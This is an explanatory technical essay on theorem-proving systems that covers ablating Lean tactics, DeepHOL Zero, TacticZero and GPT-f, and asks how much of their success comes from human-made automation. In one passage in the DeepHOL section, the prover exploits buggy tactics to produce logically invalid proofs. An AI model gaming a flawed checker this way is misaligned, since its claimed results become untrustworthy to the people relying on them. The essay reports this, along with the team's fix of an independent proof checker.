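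To block those calls, the experimenter would have to modify the internal code and rebuild Lean. The block would need an option that turns it on only while the prover's own proof runs, because Mathlib's proofs use `simp` throughout. It would also have to exempt the automatic checks on array bounds, or some theorem statements would no longer compile.

Leaving out Mathlib removes `norm_num`, `linarith` and `ring` but keeps `simp`, `omega`, `decide` and `grind`. As Lean's *Quick Start* explains, `grind` needs no import, and the standard library already marks lemmas for it to use. Leaving out Mathlib also removes its lemmas and definitions, including the real numbers, so the experimenter could no longer state many of the benchmark problems.

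The last option is to remove the lemmas that a tactic draws on. Library authors attach a *tag* to a lemma to make `simp`, `aesop` or `grind` use it automatically, and `aesop` groups its tagged rules into *rule sets*. The choice of which lemmas to tag and how to group them is part of the automation. In a 2024 thread in the Lean community's chat archive, Kyle Miller attributed `norm_num` losing some of its ability to a change in the set of `simp` lemmas.

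Removing tags weakens a tactic without disabling it. A prover can still give lemmas to `simp` by name, and `simp` can still calculate with specific numbers. The arithmetic procedures inside `omega` and `linarith` don't depend on these tags, so they would still work.

Removing a lemma's `aesop` tag also lasts only until the end of the file. Limperg (2022), in *Aesop dev updates*, explains that permanent removal could make a tactic's behavior depend on the order of import statements. An experiment that checks each proof in a new file has to repeat the removal in each one.

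Setting `enableSimp := false` turns off `aesop`'s built-in simplification only for that call, so a prover that writes its own calls can leave the option out. The experimenter would need to provide a renamed version of `aesop` with this option already set and ban the original. Rules that unfold definitions need to be handled separately because `aesop` applies them in another simplification pass.

For most experiments, the best choice is probably a short list of permitted tactics, each checked for nested calls to disabled ones, with masking to reduce wasted attempts. Modifying Lean is worthwhile mainly when the experimenter wants to keep a tactic such as `norm_num` but remove the `simp` inside it.

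### A ladder of bans

The ladder below removes tactics in groups, starting with those that search the most. Each rung keeps the bans from the rungs above it.

| Rung | Tactics removed | What the prover now has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | `aesop`, `grind`, `exact?`, `apply?`, `solve_by_elim`, `tauto`, hammers | Choose the lemmas and the order of steps |
| 2. Arithmetic | `omega`, `lia`, `grobner`, `linarith`, `nlinarith`, `positivity`, `ring`, `norm_num`, `decide` | Carry out calculations with lemmas and simplification |
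| 3. Simplification | `simp`, `simp_all`, `simpa`, `dsimp`, `norm_cast` | Name each equation and decide where to use it |
| 4. Rewriting and induction | `rw`, `induction`, `cases` | Write the proof as an exact term |

The first two rungs split Fan and DeDeo's fourth level, which combines search tactics and decision procedures, because a prover may be good at choosing lemmas but poor at arithmetic, or the reverse. The first rung removes `grind` because it finds lemmas and splits goals into cases as well as doing arithmetic. The narrower `lia` and `grobner` can stay until the second.

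A ban has to cover tactic options as well as tactic names. `simp +arith` adds linear arithmetic to `simp`, and `simp +decide` adds a decision procedure, so the second rung has to exclude both. Plain `simp` can still evaluate sums of specific numbers, so the second rung tests whether a prover can manage without the dedicated arithmetic procedures but doesn't remove all calculation.

If a prover's score stays about the same on the second rung but drops sharply on the third, the prover was probably relying on the lemmas that library authors had tagged for `simp`. An intermediate rung can test this by allowing only `simp only`, which uses the lemmas listed in the call instead of the default database. If the score recovers, the prover could select the equations it needed but had difficulty applying them one at a time.

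On the fourth and bottom rung, the prover uses `exact` to supply a complete proof term. The experimenter has to apply the ban inside that term too, because it can contain a block of tactics. Lean still fills in some omitted details, such as which kind of number an expression refers to. This rung is a demanding test of explicit proof writing, and a poor score on it is weak evidence about whether a prover can plan a proof by rewriting and induction.

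### Checking that the ban worked

Before running the prover, the experimenter can test the ban on a few simple proofs. On the second rung, the one-word `omega` proof that a + b + c = c + b + a should fail, while the earlier proof with three rewrites should still pass. On the third rung, `norm_num` should fail to prove x + 0 = x. The tests should run in at least two separate files to reveal any `aesop` rule that has returned.

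After the run, a program can search the finished proof terms for more evidence of whether a disabled tactic was used. `omega` and `grind` usually leave references to helper lemmas in their namespaces, `Lean.Omega` and `Lean.Grind`. The search should include any auxiliary lemmas that Lean created for the proof, because a tactic can move part of its work into one. It should stop at lemmas already in the library; otherwise it would flag a proof for citing a Mathlib theorem whose proof uses `omega`.

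Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the assumptions behind a theorem, can reveal the use of some other procedures. `native_decide` runs compiled code to settle a statement and adds the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` to the list. `bv_decide`, which sends problems about fixed-length binary numbers to an external solver, relies on the same axiom. Ordinary `decide` doesn't, so this check would miss it.

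Simplification is harder to detect, because `simp` and `rw` can use the same lemmas. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* when they collected training data for LeanHammer, which calls `aesop` and would need banning on the first rung. They extracted lemmas from finished proof terms, including lemmas that `simp` used but the proof text didn't name. But steps that replace an expression with one Lean treats as equal by definition may leave no trace in the term, so the researchers also collected the lemmas and definitions named in the text of `rw` and `simp` calls. A proof term with no trace of `simp` is therefore weak evidence that the prover never used it.

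Logs of what ran while Lean built the proof can fill part of this gap. The option `trace.aesop` logs the rules that `aesop` tried, and `trace.aesop.ruleSet` prints the rules available to it, which would confirm that an erased rule is gone. These logs include failed attempts, so a banned procedure that appears in them didn't necessarily contribute to the proof, but its presence does show that the ban was incomplete. The trace for `linarith` is less complete because, according to Mathlib's documentation, the search for multipliers runs mainly outside the part of Lean that can record intermediate steps.

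### Keeping the goals within reach

A low score on the lower rungs means little if the remaining tactics can't prove the goals within the search budget. Any theorem with an accepted proof has a proof term, so in principle `exact` can prove it. But automation can produce terms far too long for a prover to write, and the check described above might flag them because they contain the automation's helper lemmas.

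The experimenter therefore needs a reasonably short proof of each goal that uses only permitted tactics. They can start from an unrestricted proof and expand the automation. `aesop?` prints the steps, `simp?` lists the lemmas that `simp` used, and a person or another program can turn these into rewrites. Limperg warns that the scripts from `aesop?` occasionally fail and need correcting by hand. The experimenter should then check the new proof in Lean with the ban in force and confirm that it fits within the prover's step limit.

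Some goals may have no known proof within the limit. Suppose a benchmark has 200 goals, the experimenter finds short enough proofs for 140, and the prover solves 70 of those and none of the others. Its score on the full benchmark (35%) and its score on the 140 goals (50%) are both useful. The 140 goals are probably easier than average, so a comparison between rungs should use the same 140 for every rung, including the prover with all its automation.

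## DeepHOL Zero: learning without human proofs in HOL Light

In 2019 and 2020, a team at Google Research trained DeepHOL Zero, a theorem prover for the proof assistant HOL Light, without human proofs. It still used HOL Light's human-made tactics, including one that can find a whole proof by itself. The team wanted to know whether a prover needs human proofs to learn from, but their comparisons also give some idea of how much the tactics contributed.

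### The HOList environment

In *HOList*, Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) connected HOL Light to a neural prover called DeepHOL. For each goal, DeepHOL picks a tactic and a list of premises, and HOL Light returns either an error or the goals that remain. The main benchmark comes from a complex analysis library, with about 10,200 theorems for training and 3,225 for validation. The library's theorems have a fixed order, and a proof may use any earlier theorem as a premise.

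The team limited DeepHOL to 41 of HOL Light's hundreds of tactics and rules. Sarah Loos, one of the developers, called these "basic tactics" in Jason Rute's (2020) forum thread about HOList, but they include MESON, an automation tactic that searches for a proof in first-order logic. According to HOL's *MESON_TAC*, a manual page from the related proof assistant HOL4, the tactic either proves the whole goal or makes no progress. A variant, `ASM_MESON_TAC`, also uses the goal's assumptions.

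Suppose the assumptions are a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c ≤ d, and the goal is a ≤ d. A prover can call `ASM_MESON_TAC` with one premise, the lemma that x ≤ y and y ≤ z imply x ≤ z. The tactic finds a proof that applies the lemma twice, first to get a ≤ c and then to get a ≤ d. DeepHOL's network takes only the conclusion of a goal as input, here a ≤ d, so the tactic can use three assumptions that the network doesn't receive.

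Rewriting in HOL Light is also more powerful than Lean's `rw`. `REWRITE_TAC` takes a list of equations and looks for places in the goal where they apply, so it is closer to Lean's `simp only`.

DeepHOL's network ranks the 41 tactics and scores every available premise. The prover tries the highest-ranked tactics with the highest-scoring premises, then does the same for each remaining goal in a *breadth-first search*, which expands all the goals at one depth before going deeper. In each training round, the prover attempts 2,000 randomly chosen theorems, and the network learns from the successful proofs.

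### What MESON proves alone

Bansal and colleagues measured a baseline for automation alone by calling `ASM_MESON_TAC` once on each validation theorem. They then repeated the test with premises selected by a network trained on human proofs.

| Method | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| `ASM_MESON_TAC` without premises | 6.1% |
| `ASM_MESON_TAC` with learned premises | 9.2% |
| DeepHOL, best network trained only on human proofs | 32.65% |
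| DeepHOL, best loop with human proofs and reinforcement learning | 38.9% |

The best loop proved over four times as many theorems as MESON did with learned premises. But this baseline, like others that run automation alone, probably understates what MESON contributes inside the full prover. It also leaves out the other automation among the 41 tactics, such as HOL Light's simplifier.

DeepHOL's short proofs suggest that individual tactics carried out much of the reasoning. Paliwal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving*, gave DeepHOL a network that processes each formula as a graph and trained it only on human proofs. It proved 49.95% of the validation theorems, and its proofs averaged 1.93 steps. The human proofs in the training set contain about 375,000 steps for 10,200 theorems, or roughly 37 each. The prover presumably succeeded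 mostly on easier theorems, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Still, a two-step proof of a theorem in complex analysis leaves much of the detail to the tactics and the lemmas they use.

### Removing the human proofs

In the first version of their next paper, *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), Bansal, Loos and colleagues started from random weights and trained only on proofs that the prover found itself. Their best network proved 36.55% of the validation theorems, compared with 32.65% for imitation and 38.9% for the loop that also used human proofs.

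In a June 2020 revision, they used graph networks and got much higher scores. The table shows results for the final network from each of the two kinds of reinforcement learning, alongside Paliwal and colleagues' result for imitation.

| Training | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Reinforcement learning only (DeepHOL Zero) | 56.3% |
| Reinforcement learning and human proofs | 59.9% |

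Human proofs therefore added 3.6 points to reinforcement learning. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.2 points, so the choice of theorems probably doesn't explain the gap. Variation between training runs could still explain part of it. One loop took five days on about 2,000 processors, or over 25 years of processor time, so repeating runs would require a lot of computation.

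Some of DeepHOL Zero's 6-point lead over imitation may come from broader search. Its 2020 validation runs considered up to 20 actions per goal, whereas Paliwal and colleagues' prover tried the five highest-ranked tactics at each goal.

The human proofs were also an imperfect guide to using the 41 tactics. Christian Szegedy, another of the developers, said in Rute's thread that only about 60% of the human proofs could be replayed in HOList. Many used theorems derived along the way by methods that DeepHOL didn't have, and others required the user to write out a formula, which DeepHOL couldn't do. The prover's own proofs contained only steps it could take. DeepHOL Zero's lead is good evidence that a prover can learn without human proofs in this environment, but it doesn't show that human proofs are worse to train on in general.

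### How the prover finds its first premises

A network with random weights picks premises at random. If it picks 20 of the 19,262 theorems and definitions in the library, the chance of including one particular lemma is about 0.1%. Nearly all its early successes will therefore be proofs that need no premises, and training on these doesn't improve how it chooses premises. When Bansal and colleagues ran the loop without any help in exploring premises, it stalled at 7.0%.

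Their solution was to add premises that resemble the goal according to a hand-made score. Markus Rabe, a co-author, identified the method in the forum thread as *TF-IDF*, a standard technique from document search that gives rare words more weight than common ones. Here the words are the symbols in a formula. Each formula becomes a list of weights, and the score for a goal x and a premise y is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

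s(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Suppose `sin` and `cos` are rare and have weight 3, while `+` and `×` are common and have weight 1. A goal containing `sin` and `+` scores 9 / (√10 × √18) ≈ 0.67 with a lemma containing `sin` and `cos`, but only 1 / (√10 × √2) ≈ 0.22 with a lemma containing `+` and `×`. The prover would try the `sin` and `cos` lemma first, even though it has learned nothing about trigonometry.

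Bansal and colleagues also tested a loop that used the hand-made score only to find its initial proofs. It didn't stall, but it performed worse in the end than the loop that kept exploring throughout. Adding the same exploration to a loop with human proofs made no significant difference. They explain that human proofs already show which premises are useful for every training statement. The hand-made score thus replaced some of the information that human proofs would have supplied. It is also a human contribution, though a much smaller one.

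The stalled loop's 7.0% is close to the 6.1% that MESON proved without premises, which suggests but doesn't establish that the loop had learned little more than to call MESON on theorems that need no lemmas. The figures alone don't show that the same theorems were involved, and the loop could use 40 other tactics. The level at which such a loop stalls also evidently depends on the setup. In the 2019 version of the experiment, which used a different network and allowed each tactic five seconds instead of half a second, a loop that also began with random weights and had no premise exploration reached 18.3% on the validation theorems.

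### Why irrelevant premises do little harm

Exploration is much easier because MESON can succeed even when some premises are irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues measured this tolerance by adding irrelevant premises to calls that had succeeded. MESON still succeeded in 87% of cases with 8 extra premises, but in only 6% with 32. Extra premises give MESON more combinations to search, and eventually it runs out of time.

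This tolerance lets the prover make several guesses at once. Suppose a goal needs one lemma, and the hand-made score has narrowed the search to 100 equally likely candidates. A call with one premise has a 1% chance of success. A call with nine premises has a 9% chance of including the right one, and MESON then succeeds 87% of the time, for an overall chance of about 8%. With 33 premises, the chance of including the lemma rises to 33%, but the overall chance falls to about 2%. A moderately long list works best in this example and is about eight times as likely to succeed as a single guess.

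Rewriting carries a different risk, because an irrelevant equation may change the goal into something harder or impossible to prove. Bansal and colleagues considered this less common, since most irrelevant equations don't match anything in the goal.

After a step succeeds, the prover removes premises one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and keeps only those that affect the result. The network then learns from the shorter list and treats the discarded premises as negative examples. MESON thus helps identify which of the guessed lemmas were useful.

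For this reason, MESON probably affects what the prover learns as well as what it can prove. A tactic that needs exactly the right lemma would fail on most of the early guesses, leaving the network far fewer successes to learn from. Measuring this effect would require retraining the prover without MESON, because disabling MESON only in the finished prover would miss it.

### Choosing tactics and choosing premises

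Bansal and colleagues' results also help to separate learning which tactic to use from learning which premises to give it.

| Choice of tactic | Choice of premises | Statements proved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Hand-made score | About 20% |
| Learned | Hand-made score | 43% |
| Learned | Learned, with hand-made score for exploration | 64.2% |

The last two figures are cumulative, so a statement counts if the prover proved it at any point during the loop. That is why 64.2% is higher than the final network's 56.3%.

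The 20% refers to training statements, so it can't be compared directly with MESON's 6.1% on the validation theorems. Loos noted that the team also trained on HOL Light's core library, whose theorems are more elementary, but excluded it from validation. The 20% still shows how much skill a prover can inherit. Without having learned from any proof, human or its own, the prover proved one training statement in five by choosing randomly among human-made tactics and using a simple measure of similarity.

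The prover's success rate rose from about 20% to 43% as it learned to choose tactics. Some of this rise probably came from extra attempts, since the run that reached 43% used about as much computing as a full loop. The rest presumably came from better choices, but a good choice might often be to call MESON at the right moment, so the result doesn't show how much the prover learned about using the other tactics.

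The further 21 points are better evidence of discovered skill, because the two runs used similar amounts of computing and differed mainly in whether the network learned to choose premises. The network learned this from its own successes and did considerably better than the hand-made score alone.

DeepHOL Zero discovered which lemmas are likely to help. It could leave much of the work of applying them to MESON and `REWRITE_TAC`, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could have learned to do that work itself.

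### The human contribution that remained

The researchers list seven training loops, which differ in their starting proofs and in how they choose premises. None removes MESON or any other tactic. In the notation introduced earlier, DeepHOL Zero's 56.3% is an S(on, on) score, and there is no S(on, off) or S(off, off) score to compare it with.

These results also don't show how often the prover used MESON. When a reader of the forum thread asked what kinds of proofs DeepHOL could find, Rute offered an "uninformed guess" that they made good use of MESON and the simplifier. The HOList website provides proofs from two reinforcement-learning loops, so anyone could count the calls to MESON, but the count wouldn't show which calls the provers needed.

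Removing MESON at test time would be fairly simple. DeepHOL's network scores a fixed list of 41 tactics, so an experimenter could mask every form of MESON, check that no remaining tactic calls it internally, and rerun the trained prover. Retraining without MESON would take about as much computation as another full training loop. The later prover TacticZero, which also learned without human proofs, chose from only nine tactics.

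DeepHOL Zero also depended on human work in the library. Stanislas Polu, an OpenAI researcher, pointed out in the same thread that the theorem statements are a form of supervision because they shape the space the prover searches. Loos agreed. People had chosen which results to state and ordered them so that earlier theorems help prove later ones. A two-step proof may be possible only because someone had already stated the right lemma.

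A prover can also learn to exploit mistakes in the tactics. Szegedy reported that in the team's first reinforcement-learning experiments, the prover found and used logically invalid steps. Some tactics mishandled premises that had their own assumptions, so the team removed those premises from the library. They also built a separate checker that reruns finished proofs through HOL Light's trusted core. According to the HOList website, about 1% of DeepHOL's proofs fail this check, apparently because of small differences between the environment and HOL Light.

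## TacticZero: learning from scratch with nine HOL4 tactics

TacticZero (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021), a prover for the proof assistant HOL4, learned without human proofs. It had nine tactics, far fewer than DeepHOL Zero, and no hand-made score for ranking premises. It proved more of the test theorems than three external automatic provers combined. Having only nine tactics makes it easier to see where each part of a proof came from, but four of them are automation tactics, and the researchers tested only on theorems they already knew these tactics could prove.

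### The nine tactics

| Tactic | Argument | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `strip_tac` | None | Introduces a variable, assumes a hypothesis or splits an "and" |
| `eq_tac` | None | Splits "if and only if" into two implications |
| `Induct_on` | One variable | Starts an induction |
| `irule` | One theorem | Works backwards from the goal to the theorem's conditions |
| `drule` | One theorem | Works forwards from an assumption to a new fact |
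| `simp` | List of theorems | Simplifies the goal |
| `fs` | List of theorems | Simplifies the goal and its assumptions |
| `rw` | List of theorems | Simplifies the goal while stripping it and splitting it into cases |
| `metis_tac` | List of theorems | Searches for a complete proof in first-order logic |

The last four are the automation tactics. HOL4's `rw` is much stronger than Lean's `rw`, which rewrites with a single named fact. `simp`, `fs` and `rw` all use a default collection of library lemmas, so even `rw[]`, with an empty list, can use many facts that the prover never named. `metis_tac` does much the same job as HOL Light's MESON and uses only the goal's assumptions and the theorems listed in the call.

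### What the agent learns to choose

TacticZero records every partial proof it builds. Each partial proof is a *fringe*, a set of goals that, once all proved, would prove the theorem. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that p ∧ q implies p ∧ q. Stripping it leaves two goals, that p and q imply p and that p and q imply q. If the agent then inducts on p in the first goal, it gets a worse fringe, with three goals. It can return to the two-goal fringe and call `simp[]` instead, which proves the first goal immediately.

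A neural network gives each goal a score for how easy it looks, and the score of a fringe is the sum over its goals. The agent picks a fringe with probability proportional to the exponential of this sum. If the two-goal fringe scores −1 and the three-goal fringe scores −2.5, the agent is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to pick the first. It works on the first goal in the chosen fringe, picks a tactic, and then picks the arguments one at a time. The probability of a whole action a in state s is the product of these choices:

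π(a | s) = π(fringe | s) × π(tactic | goal) × π(argument 1 | goal, tactic) × π(argument 2 | goal, tactic, argument 1) × …

Training uses a *policy gradient*, which makes each choice more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. The agent gets 5 points for a proof, or 15 if it has rarely proved the theorem before, and loses 5 for a failed attempt. Because complete proofs are rare at first, it also gets 0.1 points for a step that produces new goals and 0.2 for one that closes a goal. If the agent fails on a theorem it has proved before, training replays one of its recent proofs.

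The small rewards favour automation directly, since a call to `fs` that closes a goal is rewarded immediately. The goal scores also depend on the available tactics, because the network rates a goal as easy if these nine tactics tend to prove it. The learned search would therefore probably need new scores if the automation tactics were removed.

The agent still gets some human help besides the tactics. It can choose as premises only theorems that come earlier in the library and belong to theories the goal mentions. The network that turns formulas into numbers was pretrained to compress and reconstruct 4,360 definitions and theorems from the library, though not on any proofs. Tactic arguments have to be existing theorems or variables from the goal, so the agent can discover ways to combine these but cannot state an intermediate lemma of its own. Minchao Wu's PhD thesis, *Learning Systems for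 Interactive Theorem Proving*, later proposed a solution to this "cut-formula problem".

### Results on the test theorems

Wu and colleagues trained TacticZero on 80% of a set of 1,342 theorems and tested it on the remaining 268. Each method had ten seconds per theorem. The hammers, which used the provers E, Vampire and Z3, had access to the same candidate premises as TacticZero.

| Method | Theorems proved | Share of 268 |
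|---|---|---|
| `metis_tac[]`, one call | 13 | 4.9% |
| Z3, all candidate premises | 41 | 15.3% |
| Vampire, all candidate premises | 47 | 17.5% |
| E, all candidate premises | 68 | 25.4% |
| All three hammers, 128 selected premises | 112 | 41.8% |
| TacticZero | 132 | 49.3% |

TacticZero proved 71 theorems that the combined hammers did not, and the hammers proved 51 that TacticZero did not. Both proved another 61. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 71 to 51 would occur about 9% of the time, so chance could explain TacticZero's lead. The results do show that the two have different strengths, since together they proved 183 theorems, or 68% of the total.

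The 4.9% for `metis_tac[]` is a poor estimate of what automation could do without a trained agent, because the empty lemma list gives the tactic almost no facts about the functions in a theorem. For example, the paper's appendix includes a proof that two lists are equal exactly when their reversals are equal. Without further facts, `metis_tac` has to treat reversal as an arbitrary function, which could give the same output for two different lists. TacticZero's agent strips the goal twice and gives `metis_tac` the lemma that reversing a list twice gives back the original, and the tactic proves the theorem from it.

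The baseline, a single `metis_tac[]` call, also omits induction and the other automation tactics. Another theorem in the appendix states that two filters can be applied to a list in either order. The agent proved it by induction on the list and closed both cases with `rw[]`. A much better baseline for this prover would be a short script, with no learning, that tries induction on each variable in turn and calls `rw[]` on the resulting subgoals.

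Wu and colleagues also tested an untrained agent, along with breadth-first and depth-first searches that picked tactics and arguments at random. They describe the random searches as the second-worst of the baselines and conclude that a systematic search needs well-chosen tactics and arguments to succeed.

In an earlier talk titled *Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Theorem Proving in HOL4*, Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2020) reported an experiment that applied the same nine tactics to theorems about lists. With one attempt per theorem, an agent choosing at random proved 42 theorems, and an agent trained for 1,000 rounds proved 149. The trained agent had practised on these theorems, so some of the difference may come from remembering particular proofs. But the tactics are unlikely to explain the extra 107 proofs, because both agents had the same ones.

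### Theorems chosen to suit the tactics

The list experiment began with 444 theorems, and Wu and colleagues report that only 198 of them were provable with the nine tactics. The trained agent proved 149, which is 75% of the provable theorems but 34% of all 444. Random choices proved 21% of the provable theorems and 9% of the total.

For the 2021 paper, the researchers kept only theorems "known to be provable" with the nine tactics. Their description of the set doesn't explain how they knew. If they relied on proofs from earlier versions of the agent, the benchmark would favour theorems that this kind of agent can prove. Either way, every theorem in the set can be proved with the automation available to the agent. TacticZero's 49.3% is a share of those theorems, not of HOL4's core library.

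The selection avoids wasting training time on theorems the nine tactics cannot prove, which provide no useful reward. But it also excludes theorems from the test set that a hammer could prove and the tactics could not, without excluding those that only the tactics can prove. TacticZero's lead over the hammers might therefore have been smaller or reversed on an unfiltered sample.

TacticZero also should not be ranked against provers tested on other sets. *TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2018) reported that its HOL4 prover, which learned from human proofs, re-proved 39% of 7,902 theorems in five seconds. TacticZero's 49.3% is higher, but it comes from different theorems and a different time limit.

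This selection of theorems would tend to exaggerate the drop in an ablation, because every theorem has a proof with automation tactics, but some may have no reasonably short proof without them.

### Changing the search and the network

Wu and colleagues ablated the learned search but kept all nine tactics. In each run, a fixed rule replaced the learned choice of fringe, while the trained networks still chose the tactics and arguments. Every version had 50 steps per theorem.

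| Search strategy | Theorems proved | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (full TacticZero) | 132 | 5.00 |
| Breadth-first, two highest-ranked tactics | 116 | 3.10 |
| Always the newest fringe | 112 | 6.94 |
| Breadth-first, two sampled tactics | 99 | 3.25 |
| Best depth-first version | 96 | 6.21 |

The learned search proved 16 more theorems than the best fixed strategy, a difference of 6 percentage points. In an unpaired test on 268 theorems, this would not be statistically significant. Part of the difference may come from the step limit. Wu and colleagues calculate that breadth-first search with two branches can reach a depth of only five in 50 steps, so it could not find longer proofs. The networks for tactics and arguments had also trained alongside the learned search, so the fixed strategies put them in situations they had rarely encountered in training. A test-time ban on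 tactics would do the same.

If the difference is real, it is evidence of discovered skill, because the agent learned from its own attempts when to abandon a partial proof. But the experiment does not measure how much the agent relied on automation. The fixed strategies could still call `fs` and `metis_tac`, which probably helps explain why even the weaker ones proved many theorems.

Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024), in *BAIT*, re-ran TacticZero with different networks for reading the formulas. They used 1,185 of the original theorems and held back 237 of these for validation. The documentation page *TacticZero Experiments* describes the HOL4 environment and dataset as those of the original paper. TacticZero proved 43.0% of the validation theorems with its original network, 64.6% with a network that reads formulas as graphs, and 63.3% with a transformer, the type of network used in most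 language models.

A gain of more than 20 points with the same tactics shows that the score depends heavily on the learned part of the prover, not only on access to automation. But not all of the gain is discovered skill. Lamont and colleagues first trained the two new networks to predict useful premises, using records of which theorems in the HOL4 library depend on which others. They excluded the theorems used in the proving experiment, but the records still contain information from human proofs. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of the better networks.

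All three versions proved over 90% of their training theorems at least once during training. This is less surprising because the training set contained only theorems known to be provable with these tactics.

### Dividing the credit for one proof

Wu and colleagues highlight TacticZero's proof of the theorem `EVERY2_DROP`. `EVERY2 R l1 l2` means that the lists `l1` and `l2` have the same length and that the relation `R` holds between each pair of matching entries. `DROP n` removes the first `n` entries of a list. The theorem is that if `EVERY2 R` holds for two lists, it still holds after dropping the first `n` entries from each. For example, each entry of [1, 2, 3] is less than the matching entry of [4, 5, 6], and the same is true of [2, 3] and [5, 6], the lists left after dropping one entry from each.

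Here is the agent's proof, after the researchers removed unnecessary arguments from the calls to `fs`:

```
Induct_on `n`
>- (strip_tac >> fs[])
>- (Induct_on `l1`
    >- fs[]
    >- (rpt strip_tac >> fs[]))
```

The symbol `>-` introduces the proof of the next goal, `>>` means "then", and `rpt` repeats a tactic. The two inductions leave three cases:

1. If n is 0, dropping n entries changes nothing, so the conclusion is the same as the assumption.
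2. If the theorem holds for n and the first list is empty, the second list must be empty too, and there is nothing to drop.
3. If the theorem holds for n and the first list has at least one entry, so does the second. Dropping n + 1 entries from each list is the same as removing the first entry and then dropping n. The theorem for n covers the shorter lists.

`fs` closes all three cases. In the third, it has to unfold `DROP` and `EVERY2` for a non-empty list, break up the second list and apply the induction hypothesis. The agent gave `fs` some theorems as arguments, but the proof works without them. The reasoning inside `fs` is inherited from the people who wrote the simplifier and chose its default lemmas. `Induct_on`, which is also human-made, generates the cases and induction hypotheses automatically.

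The agent may have discovered the plan of using induction on n and then on the first list. The order matters because the induction hypothesis for n must cover all lists to apply to the shorter ones in the third case. If the agent had fixed the two lists before starting the induction, the hypothesis would have covered only those lists. The proof uses the second induction only to split the first list into empty and non-empty cases, and never needs its hypothesis. None of the nine tactics is designed to make that split without induction, so the agent used `Induct_on`.

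The human proof in the library instead cuts each list at position n, splits into cases on whether n exceeds the list's length, and uses about a dozen tactic calls. The agent evidently didn't copy its plan from that proof. But only n and the two lists are suitable for induction, so there are just six ways to choose a first and second variable. A script that tried all six, calling `strip_tac` and `fs` on each case, would find the same proof without any training.

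Disabling `fs` alone would probably show little, because `simp`, `rw` and `metis_tac` might close the same cases. But disabling all four would leave the agent with no general way to replace `DROP 0 l1` with `l1`. A fair ablation would therefore add a basic rewriting tactic that applies one named equation at a time. The third case would then take several steps, and the agent would have to choose the definitions and apply the induction hypothesis itself.

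If the trained agent still chose the two inductions but got stuck inside the cases, it would have kept the plan but lacked the skill to carry it out. If it stopped choosing them, its plan may have depended on `fs` finishing each case. Retraining without the four automation tactics would show whether the method can learn the details too. The original training took two weeks on one GPU, so this would take far less compute than retraining DeepHOL Zero without MESON.

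## The same method in Metamath and in Lean: GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

DeepHOL Zero and TacticZero had automation tactics throughout training and testing. Two other methods, OpenAI's early language-model prover GPT-f and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, ran both in Lean and in Metamath, a proof assistant with almost no automation. Running the same method in both systems is a natural experiment on automation, but an imperfect one, because much besides the tactics also changes.

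### Proof by substitution

Metamath has only one kind of proof step. The prover cites an axiom or an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables so that the conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses, with the same substitutions, become the new goals.

Suppose the goal is that (A − 2) + 2 = A for any real number A. One possible first step cites the library theorem `ee10an`, a rule of pure logic:

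```
Theorem:        from  φ → ψ,  χ  and  (ψ ∧ χ) → θ,  conclude  φ → θ

Substitutions:  φ = "A is real"        θ = "(A − 2) + 2 = A"
                ψ = "A is complex"     χ = "2 is complex"

New goals:      1. if A is real, then A is complex
                2. 2 is complex
                3. if A and 2 are complex, then (A − 2) + 2 = A
```

The library has a theorem for each new goal, so the proof takes four steps. The first step is the hardest to find because the goal determines only φ and θ, and the prover has to generate ψ and χ.

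In Lean, either of these proofs takes one step:

```
example (A : ℝ) : (A - 2) + 2 = A := by
  ring

example (A : ℝ) : (A - 2) + 2 = A := by
  exact sub_add_cancel A 2
```

The first proof uses automation. The second cites a lemma that serves the same purpose as the Metamath theorem for goal 3, so automation isn't the only reason the Lean proof is shorter. The other three Metamath steps establish what kind of numbers A and 2 are and pass that information along. Lean determines this when it reads the statement.

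In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, the paper that introduced GPT-f, Polu and Sutskever (2020) estimate that a whole Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal mathematics it formalises, compared with 1 to 3 times for proofs in Coq, HOL Light and Lean.

### Teaching arithmetic by example

Adding two three-digit integers takes an average of 19 steps in the Metamath proofs that Polu and Sutskever generated, and an 18-digit division takes 292. Most other proof assistants can do either with a single tactic. Because Metamath lacks such tactics, Polu and Sutskever wrote programs to generate the proofs and added a few hundred of these proofs to GPT-f's training data, alongside the human proofs from Metamath's main library.

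Adding about 100 examples of each kind raised the 700-million-parameter model's success rate at proving new nine-digit additions from 12% to 76%. On algebraic identities of the kind that `ring` proves, its success rate rose from 7% to 82%.

GPT-f had to carry out these procedures step by step, which a prover that calls `ring` never does. But it learned them from proofs that a human-written program had generated, so the skill is still inherited. Human procedures can therefore enter a prover through its training data even when the proof assistant has no automation tactics.

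Polu and Sutskever then trained GPT-f on its own proofs of the training theorems, in a form of expert iteration. The model also learned to predict whether a goal was provable, and used the prediction to choose which goal to work on next. After two rounds, its success rate on about 1,000 held-out library theorems rose from 42.6% to 47.2%. Without the prediction, two rounds raised it only to 43.2%, so most of the gain apparently came from choosing goals better.

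Even with almost no automation available, GPT-f gained more from the skill it inherited through pretraining than from its own trial and error. The same model reached only 31.6% when it started from random weights, 11 points less than when it was pretrained on web text, code and mathematical papers.

### The same competition problems in both systems

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) introduced *MiniF2F*, the benchmark of competition problems that later Lean provers adopted, and tested GPT-f on it in both Metamath and Lean. Both versions had about 700 million parameters and the same pretraining, and each was then trained on proofs from its own system's library. Each search could expand up to 128 goals and try 16 steps at each.

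They also ran a baseline in Lean without a neural network. This *tidy baseline* applies a fixed list of 17 tactics to the goal, then to the resulting goals, and so on. The list includes `nlinarith`, `linarith`, `norm_num` and `ring_nf`, a relative of `ring`.

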